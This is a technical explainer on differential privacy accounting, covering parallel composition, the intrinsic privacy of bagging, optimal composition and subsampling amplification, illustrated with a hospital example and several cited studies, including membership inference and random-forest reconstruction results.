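McSherry requires a split that is "independent of the actual data". Suppose the engineers sort the patients by age and cut the list after every 1,000. Removing the youngest patient moves one person across each of the nine cuts. The first nine parts each lose one record and gain another, and the tenth loses one, which makes 19 changes. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues' general theorem adds up the changes in every part, so ten algorithms with ε = 1 and δ = 0 have a joint ε of at most 19.

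That is almost twice the simple sum. The sum would be 10 if each model had ε = 1 with respect to the full dataset, but nine of them have ε = 2, because removing one patient changes two records in each of their parts. Fixing the age limits before the engineers see the data solves the problem, since removing one patient then leaves everyone else in the same part.

Splitting by row number works under replace-one, but it has the same flaw under add/remove if deleting a row renumbers the rest. Splitting by the last digit of a permanent patient number works under both definitions, provided a replacement record inherits the old number. Assigning each patient to a part independently at random also keeps the other patients in their parts.

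The list of parts must not depend on the data either. If the hospital trained one model for every diagnosis in its records, the existence of a model for a very rare disease would reveal that some patient has it. PINQ therefore makes the user name the parts in advance and returns an empty part if no record matches. Software can still depart from the theory. For example, *Sampling and Partitioning for Differential Privacy* (Ebadi, Antignac and Sands, 2016) demonstrates an attack on PINQ's sampling operation. The paper also shows how to implement a range of sampling and partitioning methods correctly.

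### Patients in several parts

If each record is one admission and the hospital splits the records by month, a patient with admissions in three different months has records in three parts. Removing all of her data changes three models, so the officer has to use composition over three models. Simple addition gives (3, 3 × 10⁻⁶). If each model has the Gaussian privacy loss described earlier, the exact bound is ε ≈ 1.7 at the same δ. In general, the guarantee for a patient with one record in each of r parts requires composition over r models, so splitting the records doesn't improve her guarantee when r = N.

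*On the Choice of Databases in Differential Privacy Composition* (2022) describes an example in which one person's data can affect 365 databases, so parallel composition gives a bound of 365 times the largest ε. The paper points out that this is simple addition and that advanced composition usually gives a much better bound.

The same reasoning applies when the groups overlap by design. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues consider ambulances that each serve at most three hospitals. Publishing a noisy count of ambulances for every hospital is 3ε-differentially private, however many hospitals there are. The guarantee depends on the largest number of groups that any one possible record could belong to, which Smith and colleagues call the maximum overlap. If the hospital trains separate models on women, on patients over 65 and on diabetics, the maximum overlap is three, because one patient could belong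 to all three groups.

Smith and colleagues show that computing the maximum overlap of many groups exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. To bound the overlap instead, they draw a graph with one point per query and a line between any two queries that could share a record. They then colour the points so that no line joins two of the same colour. Queries that share a record all need different colours, so the number of colours is never below the overlap, and a colouring gives a valid privacy bound even if it uses more colours than necessary. On real census queries, this method reduced the noise by 36% on average and by up to 58.5%.

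### When splitting is worthwhile

Splitting the data lowers ε, but each model trains on only a tenth of the patients. Suppose the hospital publishes ten averages, adding Gaussian noise to the sum behind each one. If each average covers a separate 1,000 patients and the noise in its sum has standard deviation s, the noise in the average has standard deviation s/1,000. If every average instead covers all 10,000 patients, the same joint guarantee requires √10 times as much noise in each sum, but dividing by 10,000 reduces it to √10·s/10,000, about a third of the noise with separate parts.

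When every model could use every patient's data, splitting the data just to lower the total ε can make the results worse. Splitting makes more sense when the models concern different groups anyway, or when a method needs fresh data at each stage.

Correcting a model's confidence is one such method. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners*, found that classifiers trained with DP-SGD are often much too confident in their predictions. They train the classifier on 90% of the data and use the other 10% to fit a small correction, such as a single number that divides the model's scores. Both stages use DP-SGD with the same (ε, δ), and the joint guarantee is also (ε, δ). The second stage uses the trained classifier, so this is the adaptive form of the rule. Across seven tasks, the correction reduced the average gap between confidence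 and accuracy by a factor of 3.1. On food photographs at ε = 8, the gap fell from 15.4 to 5.4 percentage points, while accuracy fell only from 75.8% to 75.4%.

*Differentially Private Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (Niu, Nori and colleagues, 2022) applies the rule to estimates of how a treatment's effect varies between people. One of its methods fits three models on separate samples. The first estimates each person's chance of getting the treatment, the second predicts outcomes with and without it, and the third uses both to estimate the effect. If each model has a privacy loss of ε, publishing all three gives a total loss of ε, whereas simple addition for models trained on the same data would give 3ε. Statisticians often split the sample for such methods already, because fitting every stage to the same people can bias the result. In those cases, the lower privacy loss requires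 no further splitting. In simulations, however, the added noise reduced accuracy more in these multi-stage methods than in single-stage ones.

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *When Privacy Hurts Mergeability*, fine-tune one private copy of a public pretrained model for each task, on disjoint datasets. They calculate each copy's guarantee with RDP and take the largest ε and the largest δ for the release of all the copies. Merging the copies into one model is post-processing. Their theorem assumes that each example belongs to at most one task. It would not cover the hospital's readmission and sepsis models if they were trained on the same patients' records, even if the engineers kept the two datasets in separate files.

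### An attacker who knows only the distribution

Everything so far assumes an attacker who may know every record except one. Breutigam and Reischuk (2026), in *Parallel Composition for Statistical Privacy*, consider a weaker attacker who knows the records' distribution but none of their values. Their definition of (ε, δ)-statistical privacy compares two possible values of one patient's record using the same inequality as differential privacy, but the probabilities also cover everyone else's data, which the attacker sees as random.

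The other patients then serve as noise, and the hospital can publish exact answers. If half of all patients smoke, the number of smokers among 256 patients has a standard deviation of 8, which partly hides each patient. Combining exact answers about the same people can still expose one of them. For example, if the hospital publishes the number of smokers among all its patients and the number among all but one, the difference reveals whether that patient smokes.

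Breutigam and Reischuk therefore split the records at random, keep the split secret and answer each query from its own part. If the records are independent draws from one distribution, the N answers together are (ε, δ)-statistically private with

δ = Σ (n_i/n)·δ_i(ε),

where n_i is the size of part i and δ_i(ε) is the δ that answer i needs on its own at that ε. A patient's record lands in part i with probability n_i/n. The answers from the other parts are independent of it and drop out, much as in the proof for differential privacy. The result is a weighted average of the δ values, where ordinary parallel composition takes the maximum. A similar formula holds when later queries depend on earlier answers.

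This guarantee depends on what the attacker does not know. An attacker who knew who was in a part and knew 255 of its 256 records could work out the last one from the exact count. Parallel composition under differential privacy does not require the split to be secret or assume anything about how the data arose.

For queries like those in Breutigam and Reischuk's example, adding noise to answers from the full data gives better privacy than their method at the same accuracy, and it also protects against the stronger attacker. They report that their method allows many more queries than differential privacy at the same accuracy. With n = 32,768 patient records, 128 queries about a property that half the records have, and ε = 0.01, they get δ = 0.045, and they calculate that differential privacy with Gaussian noise on the full data could answer only 12 such queries. The figure of 12 comes from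 a general noise formula by Kairouz and colleagues, which is very loose when δ is this large. Using the exact Gaussian loss distribution instead gives about 16,000 queries. At equal accuracy, the noise in each full-data count has a standard deviation of about 1,020 patients, and 128 such counts together reveal less about one patient than a single count with noise of standard deviation 8. The δ of 0.045 is also more than a thousand times 1/n.

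## Drawing one random sample and splitting it among the models

If the hospital draws a separate random sample for each model, the same patient can end up in several samples. Parallel composition then no longer applies, so the officer has to add up the models' guarantees again. Liu, Jia and Gong (2020), in *On the Intrinsic Differential Privacy of Bagging*, proved a bound smaller than that sum for bagging without added noise. Each of the N base models trains on k records picked at random from n. The training is non-private, so a patient is protected only by the chance that her record goes unused.

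Their main theorem is about sampling with replacement, where every draw is from the full dataset and the same record can come up more than once. Under add/remove, and for any learning algorithm, the joint release of all N models satisfies

(Nk·ln((n+1)/n), 1 − ((n−1)/n)^(Nk))-differential privacy.

When n is large, ε is close to Nk/n. One dataset in the experiments is MNIST, which has n = 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. For ten models with k = 1,000 each, ε ≈ 0.167 and δ ≈ 0.1535. This δ is about 9,000 times 1/n, and no choice of N and k can bring δ below 1/n. But the theorem is a useful test of composition, because simple counting gives the exact δ to compare with the sum.

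### Sorting the samples for one model

Liu and colleagues first prove a guarantee for the sample and then carry it over to the model. For N = 1, the sample is a list of k records in the order of drawing. Let D have n records, and let D′ be a neighbouring dataset. Every possible list belongs to one of three groups:

- Γ₁, the lists that can come from D only
- Γ₂, the lists that can come from D′ only
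- Γ₃, the lists that can come from either.

Each list that can come from D has probability 1/n^k. The same holds for D′, with its own size in place of n.

Suppose D′ has one record more than D. Every list from D can then also come from D′, so Γ₁ is empty. A list in Γ₃ has probability 1/n^k under D and 1/(n+1)^k under D′. For any set S of lists,

Pr[sample from D ∈ S] ≤ ((n+1)/n)^k · Pr[sample from D′ ∈ S].

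This inequality needs ε = k·ln((n+1)/n) and no δ.

Now suppose D′ is D without record x. Γ₁ consists of all the lists that contain x. One draw misses x with probability (n−1)/n, and all k draws miss it with probability ((n−1)/n)^k. Γ₁ therefore has probability 1 − ((n−1)/n)^k under D and zero under D′. No finite ε can make up for a zero, so δ has to cover the whole of Γ₁. The lists in Γ₃ are less likely under D than under D′ and need no allowance at all, which gives

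Pr[sample from D ∈ S] ≤ Pr[sample from D′ ∈ S] + 1 − ((n−1)/n)^k.

The guarantee must hold whether D′ is larger or smaller than D. Liu and colleagues take ε from the larger D′ and δ from the smaller one, so the sample is

(k·ln((n+1)/n), 1 − ((n−1)/n)^k)-differentially private.

If D has three records a, b and c, and k = 2, there are nine possible lists, each with probability 1/9. If D′ is D without c, only aa, ab, ba and bb remain possible. The other five lists contain c, so δ = 5/9 = 1 − (2/3)². If D′ instead adds a fourth record d to D, there are 16 possible lists, each with probability 1/16. The nine lists without d are then 16/9 = (4/3)² times as likely under D as under D′.

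The count treats all records as distinct. The bound still holds when some records are identical, because duplicates only make D and D′ harder to tell apart.

The last step, training, uses only the sample and the learning algorithm's own random choices, so it is post-processing and the model has the same guarantee as the sample. For MNIST with k = 1,000, that guarantee is (0.0167, 0.0165)-differential privacy.

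### The ε is unnecessary

The same counting shows that one model is (0, 1 − ((n−1)/n)^k)-differentially private, which is slightly stronger than the guarantee Liu and colleagues state because it has the same δ but ε = 0. Removing a record requires no ε, as the second inequality shows. Adding a record requires none either if the analyst uses δ instead, because the total variation distance between samples from n and from n + 1 records is 1 − (n/(n+1))^k, which is a little below the δ that the theorem allows.

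Replace-one gives the same result more directly. If x′ takes the place of x, the lists that contain neither record have the same probability under D and D′. Only lists with x can come from D alone, so again ε = 0 and δ = 1 − ((n−1)/n)^k. The general conversion from add/remove gives a much worse figure. For ten MNIST models, it turns (ε, δ) = (0.167, 0.1535) into about (0.33, 0.335), although the true δ is still 0.1535.

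### One draw for all the models

By the standard composition theorem, N models together have

ε = Nk·ln((n+1)/n) and δ = N(1 − ((n−1)/n)^k).

Liu and colleagues give this bound and call it loose. Their better proof has four steps:

1. Draw Nk records from the dataset with replacement.
2. Apply the guarantee for one sample, with Nk in place of k. The large sample is (Nk·ln((n+1)/n), 1 − ((n−1)/n)^(Nk))-differentially private.
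3. Divide the sample evenly into N groups of k records.
4. Train one base model on each group.

The division and the training use only the large sample, so both are post-processing. The N models together therefore have the guarantee from step 2, with the same ε as in the sum and a smaller δ.

The proof uses one large sample split among the N models. When sampling is with replacement, this is equivalent to drawing N small samples separately, because each draw is independent of the others and equally likely to produce any of the n records. For example, ten separate samples of 1,000 give any particular list of 10,000 records with probability 1/n^10,000, and so does one sample of 10,000. Liu and colleagues leave this step out, but their theorem depends on it because they define bagging as drawing each subsample from the dataset.

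The engineers therefore don't need to change their code. If they drew ten samples separately last year, those ten models have the smaller δ too, and the officer only has to correct the calculation.

### What the sum counts twice

The probability that a given record x is in one particular sample is 1 − ((n−1)/n)^k. Multiplying this by N gives the average number of samples that contain x. The single-draw δ is the probability that at least one sample contains x. Unlike δ, the average can be greater than 1.

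In the example with records a, b and c, suppose two models train on one record each. The sum is 1/3 + 1/3 = 6/9, and the single draw gives 5/9. The sum is larger by 1/9, the probability that both models get c, because it counts that case twice.

With ten MNIST models, a given image is in exactly one sample with probability 14.2% and in two or more with probability 1.1%. Only the overlaps separate the two bounds:

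| N | k | δ by the sum | δ by the single draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 0.00500 | 0.00499 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.1653 | 0.1535 |
| 60 | 1,000 | 0.992 | 0.632 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1.65 | 0.811 |

With 100 models, each image is in 1.65 samples on average. The summed bound then guarantees nothing, because every algorithm satisfies the definition with δ = 1. The single draw still gives a formally valid bound, but hardly anyone would accept its δ of 0.811.

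With ten models and k = 30, the two values differ by about 0.2%. When N is fairly large and δ is small, the sum overestimates δ by a fraction of roughly δ/2. That is about half a percent when δ is 1%, and a few parts in a million or less when δ is near 1/n for a dataset of this size. The better proof therefore helps most when δ is large, which is when the guarantee is weakest.

### The same δ from optimal composition

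Liu and colleagues compare their result only with the simple sum. The optimal composition theorem of Kairouz and colleagues, which is seven years older, already gives the same answer. For N models that are each (ε₁, δ₁)-private, setting i = 0 in that theorem gives

(Nε₁, 1 − (1 − δ₁)^N)-differential privacy.

One model has δ₁ = 1 − ((n−1)/n)^k, so 1 − δ₁ = ((n−1)/n)^k. Substituting this gives

1 − (1 − δ₁)^N = 1 − ((n−1)/n)^(Nk),

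which is the δ from the single draw. The ε values agree as well, since N times k·ln((n+1)/n) is Nk·ln((n+1)/n). The theorem requires the models' random choices to be independent, and separate draws with replacement meet that condition. Liu and colleagues do not make this comparison.

All of the slack therefore came from the union bound, which Steinke's proof of the standard theorem uses to replace 1 − (1 − δ₁)⋯(1 − δ_N) with the sum of the δ values. Keeping the product through the rest of the proof gives the single-draw δ without an argument about samples. The replacement barely increased the overall δ for the hospital's ten models, but it increases it more here because each model's δ is over 1%.

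For ten MNIST models at this δ, composing the pairs in Liu and colleagues' theorem gives ε ≈ 0.167, while counting the lists of 10,000 draws shows that ε = 0 is enough. But optimal composition also gives ε = 0 if it starts from the (0, δ₁) guarantee for each model.

### Why no smaller δ works for every learner

Liu and colleagues also prove that their δ is tight. For any smaller δ, there is a learning algorithm for which bagging fails the definition at every ε. Their example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new case by comparing it with stored training records. Those records are the model's parameters, so releasing N such models publishes all Nk sampled records.

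Let D′ be D without x, and let S be the set of outputs that contain x. Then S has probability 1 − ((n−1)/n)^(Nk) under D and zero under D′. Since e^ε times zero is zero for any ε, δ must be at least the probability of S under D.

Their paper describes the whole guarantee as tight, but this argument only concerns δ. The ε is not tight, since ε = 0 works with the same δ. The result also has to hold for every possible learner, so an analyst who knows that a particular algorithm reveals less than its training records may be able to prove a smaller δ for that algorithm.

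### Sampling without replacement

When sampling without replacement, a record can appear at most once. For one model, the sorting argument still applies, with sets of k records in place of lists. A given record is in the sample with probability k/n, so δ = k/n. A set of k records from D is (n+1)/(n+1−k) times as likely to be drawn from D as from a D′ with one extra record, and ε is the logarithm of this ratio.

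For N models, Liu and colleagues give

(ln((n+1)/(n+1−Nk)), Nk/n)-differential privacy.

The introduction to the conference version, *On the Intrinsic Differential Privacy of Bagging* (2021), has an extra factor of N in front of the logarithm. The theorem does not have that factor, and its proof does not need it.

The proof again draws one large sample, this time of Nk different records, and divides it into N groups. The resulting δ is Nk/n, which is no better than adding k/n for each of the N groups. The union bound is exact here because no record can be in two groups.

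Splitting one sample is a different procedure from drawing N samples, because separate samples can overlap even if no record repeats within a sample. In Liu and colleagues' definition of bagging, each subsample is drawn from the full dataset, and other work uses the term the same way. For example, *Feature Bagging Provides Stability* (2026) gives each base learner its own uniformly random subset of fixed size, drawn without replacement, and calls the method sub-bagging.

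With separate samples, each model misses record x with probability 1 − k/n, independently of the other models. All N miss it with probability (1 − k/n)^N. Sorting the possible combinations of N subsets in the same way as before gives

δ = 1 − (1 − k/n)^N,

again with ε = 0. This formula is not in Liu and colleagues' paper, but it also follows from optimal composition with δ₁ = k/n. For ten MNIST models with k = 1,000, it gives 0.1547, compared with 0.1667 for disjoint groups.

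The paper's bound of Nk/n is therefore valid for separate samples but looser than necessary. The proof that no smaller bound is possible holds only for disjoint groups. With separate samples, every learner, including the nearest-neighbour classifier, satisfies the definition with δ = 0.1547.

| Procedure | δ | N = 10, k = 1,000 | N = 100, k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With replacement, separate samples or one split sample | 1 − ((n−1)/n)^(Nk) | 0.1535 | 0.811 |
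| Without replacement, separate samples | 1 − (1 − k/n)^N | 0.1547 | 0.814 |
| Without replacement, one split sample | Nk/n | 0.1667 | impossible |

One hundred disjoint groups of 1,000 would need 100,000 images, and MNIST's training set has only 60,000.

In all three procedures, δ is the probability that a given record appears in at least one sample, so δ times n is the average number of different records used. Ten models use about 9,211 different images with replacement, about 9,282 with separate samples without replacement, and exactly 10,000 with disjoint groups. δ is lower in the first two procedures only because they train on fewer different images.

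*Federated Model Distillation with Noise-Free Differential Privacy* (2020) uses the same idea for organisations that train models together without pooling their data. Each organisation trains on a random sample of its own records and shares its model's predictions on a public dataset. The paper proves the same bounds for one sample and shows that sampling with replacement has the smaller ε and δ whenever k is above 1. Accuracy was about the same either way, so it recommends sampling with replacement. The advantage comes entirely from drawing the same record more than once, so it is tiny when k is a small fraction of n. At k = n, δ is about 0.632 with replacement and 1 without, because sampling without replacement then uses every record.

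The hospital's split of 10,000 patients into ten parts of 1,000 is the case Nk = n. If the engineers assign patients to the parts at random and then use ordinary training, the theorem gives δ = 1, which is no guarantee. Parallel composition gave (1, 10⁻⁶) for the same split only because each training algorithm already had a (1, 10⁻⁶) guarantee.

### What one sample pays for

The single-draw argument covers anything the engineers compute from the sample, not only bagging. They can choose the sixth model's architecture after looking at the first five. They can also stop after five models, since ignoring the rest of a planned sample is post-processing. They can sort the sampled records by age and give each model one age group. Parallel composition did not allow this kind of sorting, but here the guarantee applies to the sample as a whole, however the engineers divide it. Training each model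 on a single age group would no longer be ordinary bagging, though.

The privacy guarantee depends on the total number of draws, not on how they are split among the models. One model with 10,000 draws has the same guarantee as ten models with 1,000 draws each. Liu and colleagues found that with the total Nk fixed, accuracy fell as the number of models N rose, because each model had fewer examples.

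The engineers could also train all ten models on the same 1,000 draws. For MNIST, this would reduce δ for the whole release from 0.1535 to 0.0165, but it would also remove the variety between samples that bagging relies on. Sharing the draws makes more sense for models with different tasks, such as the hospital's readmission and sepsis models. In *Federated Model Distillation with Noise-Free Differential Privacy*, each organisation similarly draws its sample once, so further rounds of exchanging predictions do not add to its ε or δ.

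The guarantee doesn't cover the full release if anything else in it depends on the full dataset. In bagging, engineers often estimate accuracy by testing each model on the records its sample left out. This estimate uses the private data again, so publishing it requires a separate guarantee. Rescaling every feature by its average over all n records before training also requires one.

The draws must also be uniform. In *Differential Privacy Under Class Imbalance*, Rosenblatt, Lut and colleagues (2024) consider bagging for data in which one class is rare. They restate the theorem and conclude that its parameters are of no practical use, because a δ well below 1/n would force ε to be at most 1/n too, which they argue is too small for meaningful accuracy. Balancing the samples would put the rare class at much greater privacy risk. Suppose 600 of 60,000 patients have a rare disease, and half of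 the 10,000 draws come from those 600. A patient with the disease then has a 99.98% chance of being in at least one sample, compared with 15.35% under uniform draws. A patient without it has a chance of only about 8%, but δ has to cover the patient with the highest risk.

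## How much protection random sampling gives without added noise

Bagging without added noise needs the same δ at every ε. The count of possible samples showed that this δ is enough even at ε = 0, and the nearest-neighbour example from Liu and colleagues shows that no smaller δ works, however large ε is.

### The same δ at every ε

The guarantee for ε = 0, which Liu and colleagues do not state, also follows from a single equation. Let P be the distribution of all Nk draws from D, with replacement, and let Q be their distribution when record x is missing from the data. Then

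P = (1 − δ)Q + δR,

where R is the distribution of the lists that include x. P and Q therefore differ by at most δ on any set of lists, whichever of the two datasets comes first.

The total variation distance behind this argument was already known. Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi's *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2018) gives it as 1 − (1 − 1/n)^m for a sample of m draws with replacement, under both add/remove and replace-one. For sampling without replacement, *Improving Statistical Privacy by Subsampling* (2025) bounds the distance by m/n, the probability of drawing the sensitive record.

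An example from Balle and colleagues makes the tightness result more general. Their algorithm publishes a single bit, which is 1 if a particular record is in the sample and 0 otherwise. This bit alone requires the full δ at every ε. A learner therefore reaches the bound if its finished model reliably reveals whether one particular person was in the sample, even if it doesn't store its training records as nearest neighbours does.

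The privacy profile of such a learner is flat, while that of Gaussian noise falls steeply as ε grows. For one MNIST model with k = 300 draws from n = 60,000 images, δ ≈ 0.005. A Gaussian release has the same total variation distance if the standard deviation of its noise is 80 times the sensitivity, so δ ≈ 0.005 for both at ε = 0. At ε = 0.05, δ is still 0.005 for the sampled model but only about 9 × 10⁻⁸ for the Gaussian release.

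The flat profile most benefits attackers who want to be nearly certain. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, the Gaussian release limits the true positive rate to 0.0105%, barely better than guessing. The sampled model allows 0.51%, because an attacker who finds a person's record in the model knows that the person was in the data.

### What δ means for the people in the data

With 300 random draws from 60,000 records, each person's record has about a 0.5% chance of being used. A nearest-neighbour model would store about 300 records unaltered, so the people in the sample may have no privacy at all. The other 59,700 people have perfect privacy, since the model is exactly what it would have been without them.

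No choice of N and k avoids this problem, because δ is never below 1/n. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit, citing Dwork and Roth's *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2014) for the view that δ ≥ 1/n gives only a "just a few" guarantee. They describe this guarantee as protecting most training examples while "compromising the privacy of just a few training examples".

The phrase "a few" is accurate only when Nk is small. Liu and colleagues' largest experiment with a pretrained model uses 10,000 draws from the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and these draws include about 9,060 different images. If the hospital trained one model on 1,000 draws from its 10,000 patients, δ would be 0.095, and the model could expose about 950 patients.

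How serious this exposure is in practice depends on how much a typical model reveals about its training records.

### Attacks on models trained on samples

A dispute about a different method led to a direct test of random sampling. Dong, Zhao and Lyu had proposed replacing a training set with a much smaller artificial one, and they compared this with training on a random 1% of CIFAR-10. They tested both with membership inference, an attack that tries to tell whether a given example was in the training data. The attacker's "advantage" is twice the amount by which their success rate exceeds 50%, so it is 0 for guessing and 100% for an attacker who is always right.

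Dong and colleagues reported an advantage of 92.8% for the random 1%, measured on the sampled images plus an equal number of other images. Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022), in *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"*, repeated the test on the whole dataset, as Dong and colleagues had done for their own method, and got 1.6%.

The second figure is the right one for comparing the two methods, as Carlini and colleagues set out to do, but the first is more informative for someone whose image was in the sample. An advantage of 92.8% means that the attacker classified about 96% of the tested images correctly. A neural network trained on a small sample without noise can therefore come close to the worst case that the theorem allows, at least for revealing who was in the sample. The overall average is low because nearly all the images were left out of the sample.

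Carlini and colleagues warn against treating such averages as guarantees. An attack could identify members of a recognizable tenth of the dataset with no false positives, learn nothing about the rest, and still have a true positive rate only 1.22 times its false positive rate over the whole dataset. That ratio looks harmless and corresponds to an ε of about 0.2.

Random forests show that ordinary models can also reveal the content of their training records. A random forest is an ensemble of decision trees, and in the usual version each tree trains on n draws with replacement from n records. In *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset*, Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues (2024) trained forests of up to 100 trees, each forest on 100 records from data on criminal offenders, incomes or credit card customers. Their attack uses the structure of the trees and the number of examples of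 each class at every node, which the popular library scikit-learn stores by default. A solver then searches for the most likely dataset that fits these counts.

The attack recovered every attribute of every record from the deepest forests trained without bagging, and it still recovered around 90–95% of the data with bagging. Ferry and colleagues traced the remaining errors to the difficulty of working out how often each tree used each record. When they gave the attack the best possible guess of these counts, it came much closer to recovering everything.

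They call this protection consistent with the "(weak)" guarantee that Liu and colleagues proved, but for these forests the theorem guarantees practically nothing. One tree with n = k = 100 already has δ ≈ 0.63, and for 100 trees δ is within 10⁻⁴³ of 1. The bagged forests were somewhat harder to attack, but no proof limits what a better attack could recover.

Adding enough noise to help also reduces accuracy considerably. *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (2025) examines the same kind of attack on forests trained with differential privacy. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), meaningful privacy guarantees make reconstruction less successful, but the leaks disappear only when the forest is almost useless for prediction.

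Combining many models doesn't necessarily hide their training data either. *Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Deep Ensemble* (2021) tested membership inference against ensembles of neural networks and found a trade-off between accuracy and privacy. The attacks' success depended most on how much the base models agreed.

### Accuracy in the 2021 experiments

Liu and colleagues (2021) compared bagging with DP-SGD. For each sample size k, they calculated ε and δ from their theorem, then chose the noise level σ that gave DP-SGD the same ε and δ. They trained networks with each method for 100 epochs (passes over the training data), in one set of experiments from scratch and in the other from a network already trained on public images (ImageNet photographs for CIFAR-10 and pictures of clothing for MNIST).

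The second set also included PATE, which trains "teacher" models on disjoint parts of the private data and adds noise to their votes on how to label public examples. A "student" model then learns from the resulting labels. Liu and colleagues could not get PATE's ε as low as the other two methods', so they accepted a larger value.

| Private data and starting point | ε | δ | Bagging | DP-SGD | PATE |
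|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, from scratch | 0.005 | 0.005 | 90.66% | 16.41% | – |
| MNIST, from scratch | 0.167 | 0.154 | 98.28% | 91.95% | – |
| MNIST, pretrained on clothing | 0.08 | 0.08 | 96.87% | 81.43% | 83.31% (ε = 0.63) |
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 0.2 | 0.18 | 65.25% | 27.86% | – |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained on ImageNet | 0.02 | 0.02 | 62.22% | 11.97% | 37.8% (ε = 1.12) |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained on ImageNet | 0.2 | 0.18 | 79.55% | 30.63% | 42.55% (ε = 1.03) |

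DP-SGD learned almost nothing at the smallest budgets, where its accuracy was close to the 10% that random guessing would score on either dataset. Bagging did well at those budgets because training without noise on 300 MNIST images is enough to reach 90.66% accuracy.

All the bagging results in the table are for N = 1, meaning one model trained on one random sample, with no vote. When the total number of draws Nk was fixed, accuracy fell as N rose, in tests with up to nine models. A single model was therefore the best use of a fixed number of draws under this guarantee, which removes the main reason for bagging.

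PATE had a different disadvantage. Liu and colleagues used 250 teachers, so each trained on only 240 MNIST images or 200 CIFAR-10 images. The student then learned from the teachers' answers to between 100 and 180 queries. PATE also needs public examples that resemble the private data, so Liu and colleagues set aside 1,000 test images for this purpose.

### Why the same ε and δ did not mean the same privacy

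Matching the pairs compares the two privacy profiles at only one point, where δ is far too large for most uses. A DP-SGD run that satisfies (0.2, 0.18) also satisfies many other pairs, including some with a tiny δ and a moderately larger ε. If its privacy loss is Gaussian and it only just meets (0.2, 0.18), it has ε ≈ 2.6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. If the learner reveals its sample, the bagged model has no finite ε at that δ.

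The DP-SGD runs also used much more noise than necessary. The noise levels for CIFAR-10 match what RDP accounting gives for batches of 128 images, and RDP's conversion to (ε, δ) is very loose when δ is this large. After about 39,000 small steps, the total privacy loss is close to Gaussian, so the true guarantees are easy to estimate. The paper lists the run with σ = 4.9 at (0.2, 0.18), but its true δ is about 0.001 at ε = 0.2, and its true ε is about 0.36 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

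The paper's results include a fairer comparison for bagging. Liu and colleagues list their DP-SGD run with σ = 1.4 at (0.6, 0.45). By the same Gaussian estimate, its total variation distance is about 0.16, so it satisfies (0, 0.16), which is stronger than the (0, 0.18) of the model trained on 10,000 draws. Trained from scratch, this DP-SGD run reached 46.53%, compared with 65.25% for bagging. Bagging still does better when total variation is the only measure of privacy, but by 19 percentage points instead of the 37 in the original comparison. The DP-SGD run also has an ε of about 2 at δ = 10⁻⁵, which sampling alone cannot match.

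Liu and colleagues' DP-SGD accuracies are also far below those from later work. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) lists results that De and colleagues published in 2022 for CIFAR-10 without public data. At δ = 10⁻⁵, DP-SGD reached 56.4% with ε = 1, 65.9% with ε = 2 and 81.4% with ε = 8. The ε = 2 result is about as accurate as bagging was with δ = 0.18. Part of the improvement comes from a better network and training recipe, which might also raise bagging's accuracy, but no training recipe can lower bagging's δ.

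In *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026) report 94.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 with ImageNet pretraining. They recommend setting δ to the largest power of ten no greater than 1/n, which is 10⁻⁵ for CIFAR-10. Bagging without noise cannot meet this standard, because even a model trained on a single image has δ = 2 × 10⁻⁵.

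The hospital is unlikely to get similar accuracy on its own data, though. CIFAR-10 shows everyday objects much like those in ImageNet, so the public data already covers most of what a network needs to learn. On chest X-rays, the same type of network at ε = 1 had an AUC of only 78.52%. The AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random patient with a condition above one without it, so guessing would score 50%. Mokhtari and colleagues also found that training techniques that helped on CIFAR-10 often made no difference or worsened results on medical images.

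## Random samples and random splits when training adds noise

Random sampling alone may leave the people in the sample with no protection. If training also adds noise, they get a privacy guarantee, and the chance that they were left out of the sample strengthens it. This strengthening is called amplification by subsampling.

### Why sampling strengthens a guarantee

Suppose an algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private on whatever records it receives, and each record enters its sample with probability q, decided by a separate coin flip. This is Poisson sampling. Under add/remove, the sampling and the training together satisfy

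(ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)), qδ)-differential privacy.

The proof starts from the same equation as for noise-free sampling. Let Q be the distribution of the model when record x is missing from the data, and R its distribution when x is in the sample. If x is in the data, the model has distribution

P = (1 − q)Q + qR.

For any fixed selection of the other records, adding x produces a neighbouring dataset, so the algorithm's own guarantee applies. Averaging over all selections gives R(S) ≤ e^ε·Q(S) + δ for any set S of models. Therefore

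P(S) ≤ (1 − q)Q(S) + q(e^ε·Q(S) + δ)
= (1 + q(e^ε − 1))·Q(S) + qδ.

With P and Q exchanged, the new ε can be smaller, at −ln(1 − q(1 − e^(−ε))), and the new δ is again at most qδ.

The formula also covers training without noise. Every algorithm is (0, 1)-private, so by the formula, training on a random sample is (0, q)-private, which is the noise-free result for one model.

Sampling helps most when ε is already small. *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2023) points out that the new ε is about qε for small ε and about ε − ln(1/q) for large ε. With q = 0.1, an ε of 0.1 falls to 0.0105 and an ε of 1 to 0.159, but an ε of 8 falls only to 5.7.

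Balle and colleagues prove the same formula for samples of fixed size k drawn without replacement, with q = k/n and replace-one neighbours. Schuchardt, Stoian and colleagues (2024) note in *Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification* that, for Poisson sampling, some algorithm attains the bound at every ε, so the bound is tight if the analyst knows only (ε, δ).

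Sampling also helps protect patients with several records, since few of them are likely to land in the same batch. Schuchardt and colleagues consider 16 records under add/remove adjacency, with noise of standard deviation 5 and a sampling rate of 0.001. For (2, 10⁻⁶)-differential privacy, they can run more than 1,000 training steps if they analyse the 16 records together with the sampling, but fewer than 100 if they derive the 16-record guarantee from the guarantee for one record.

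### Ten samples or one split

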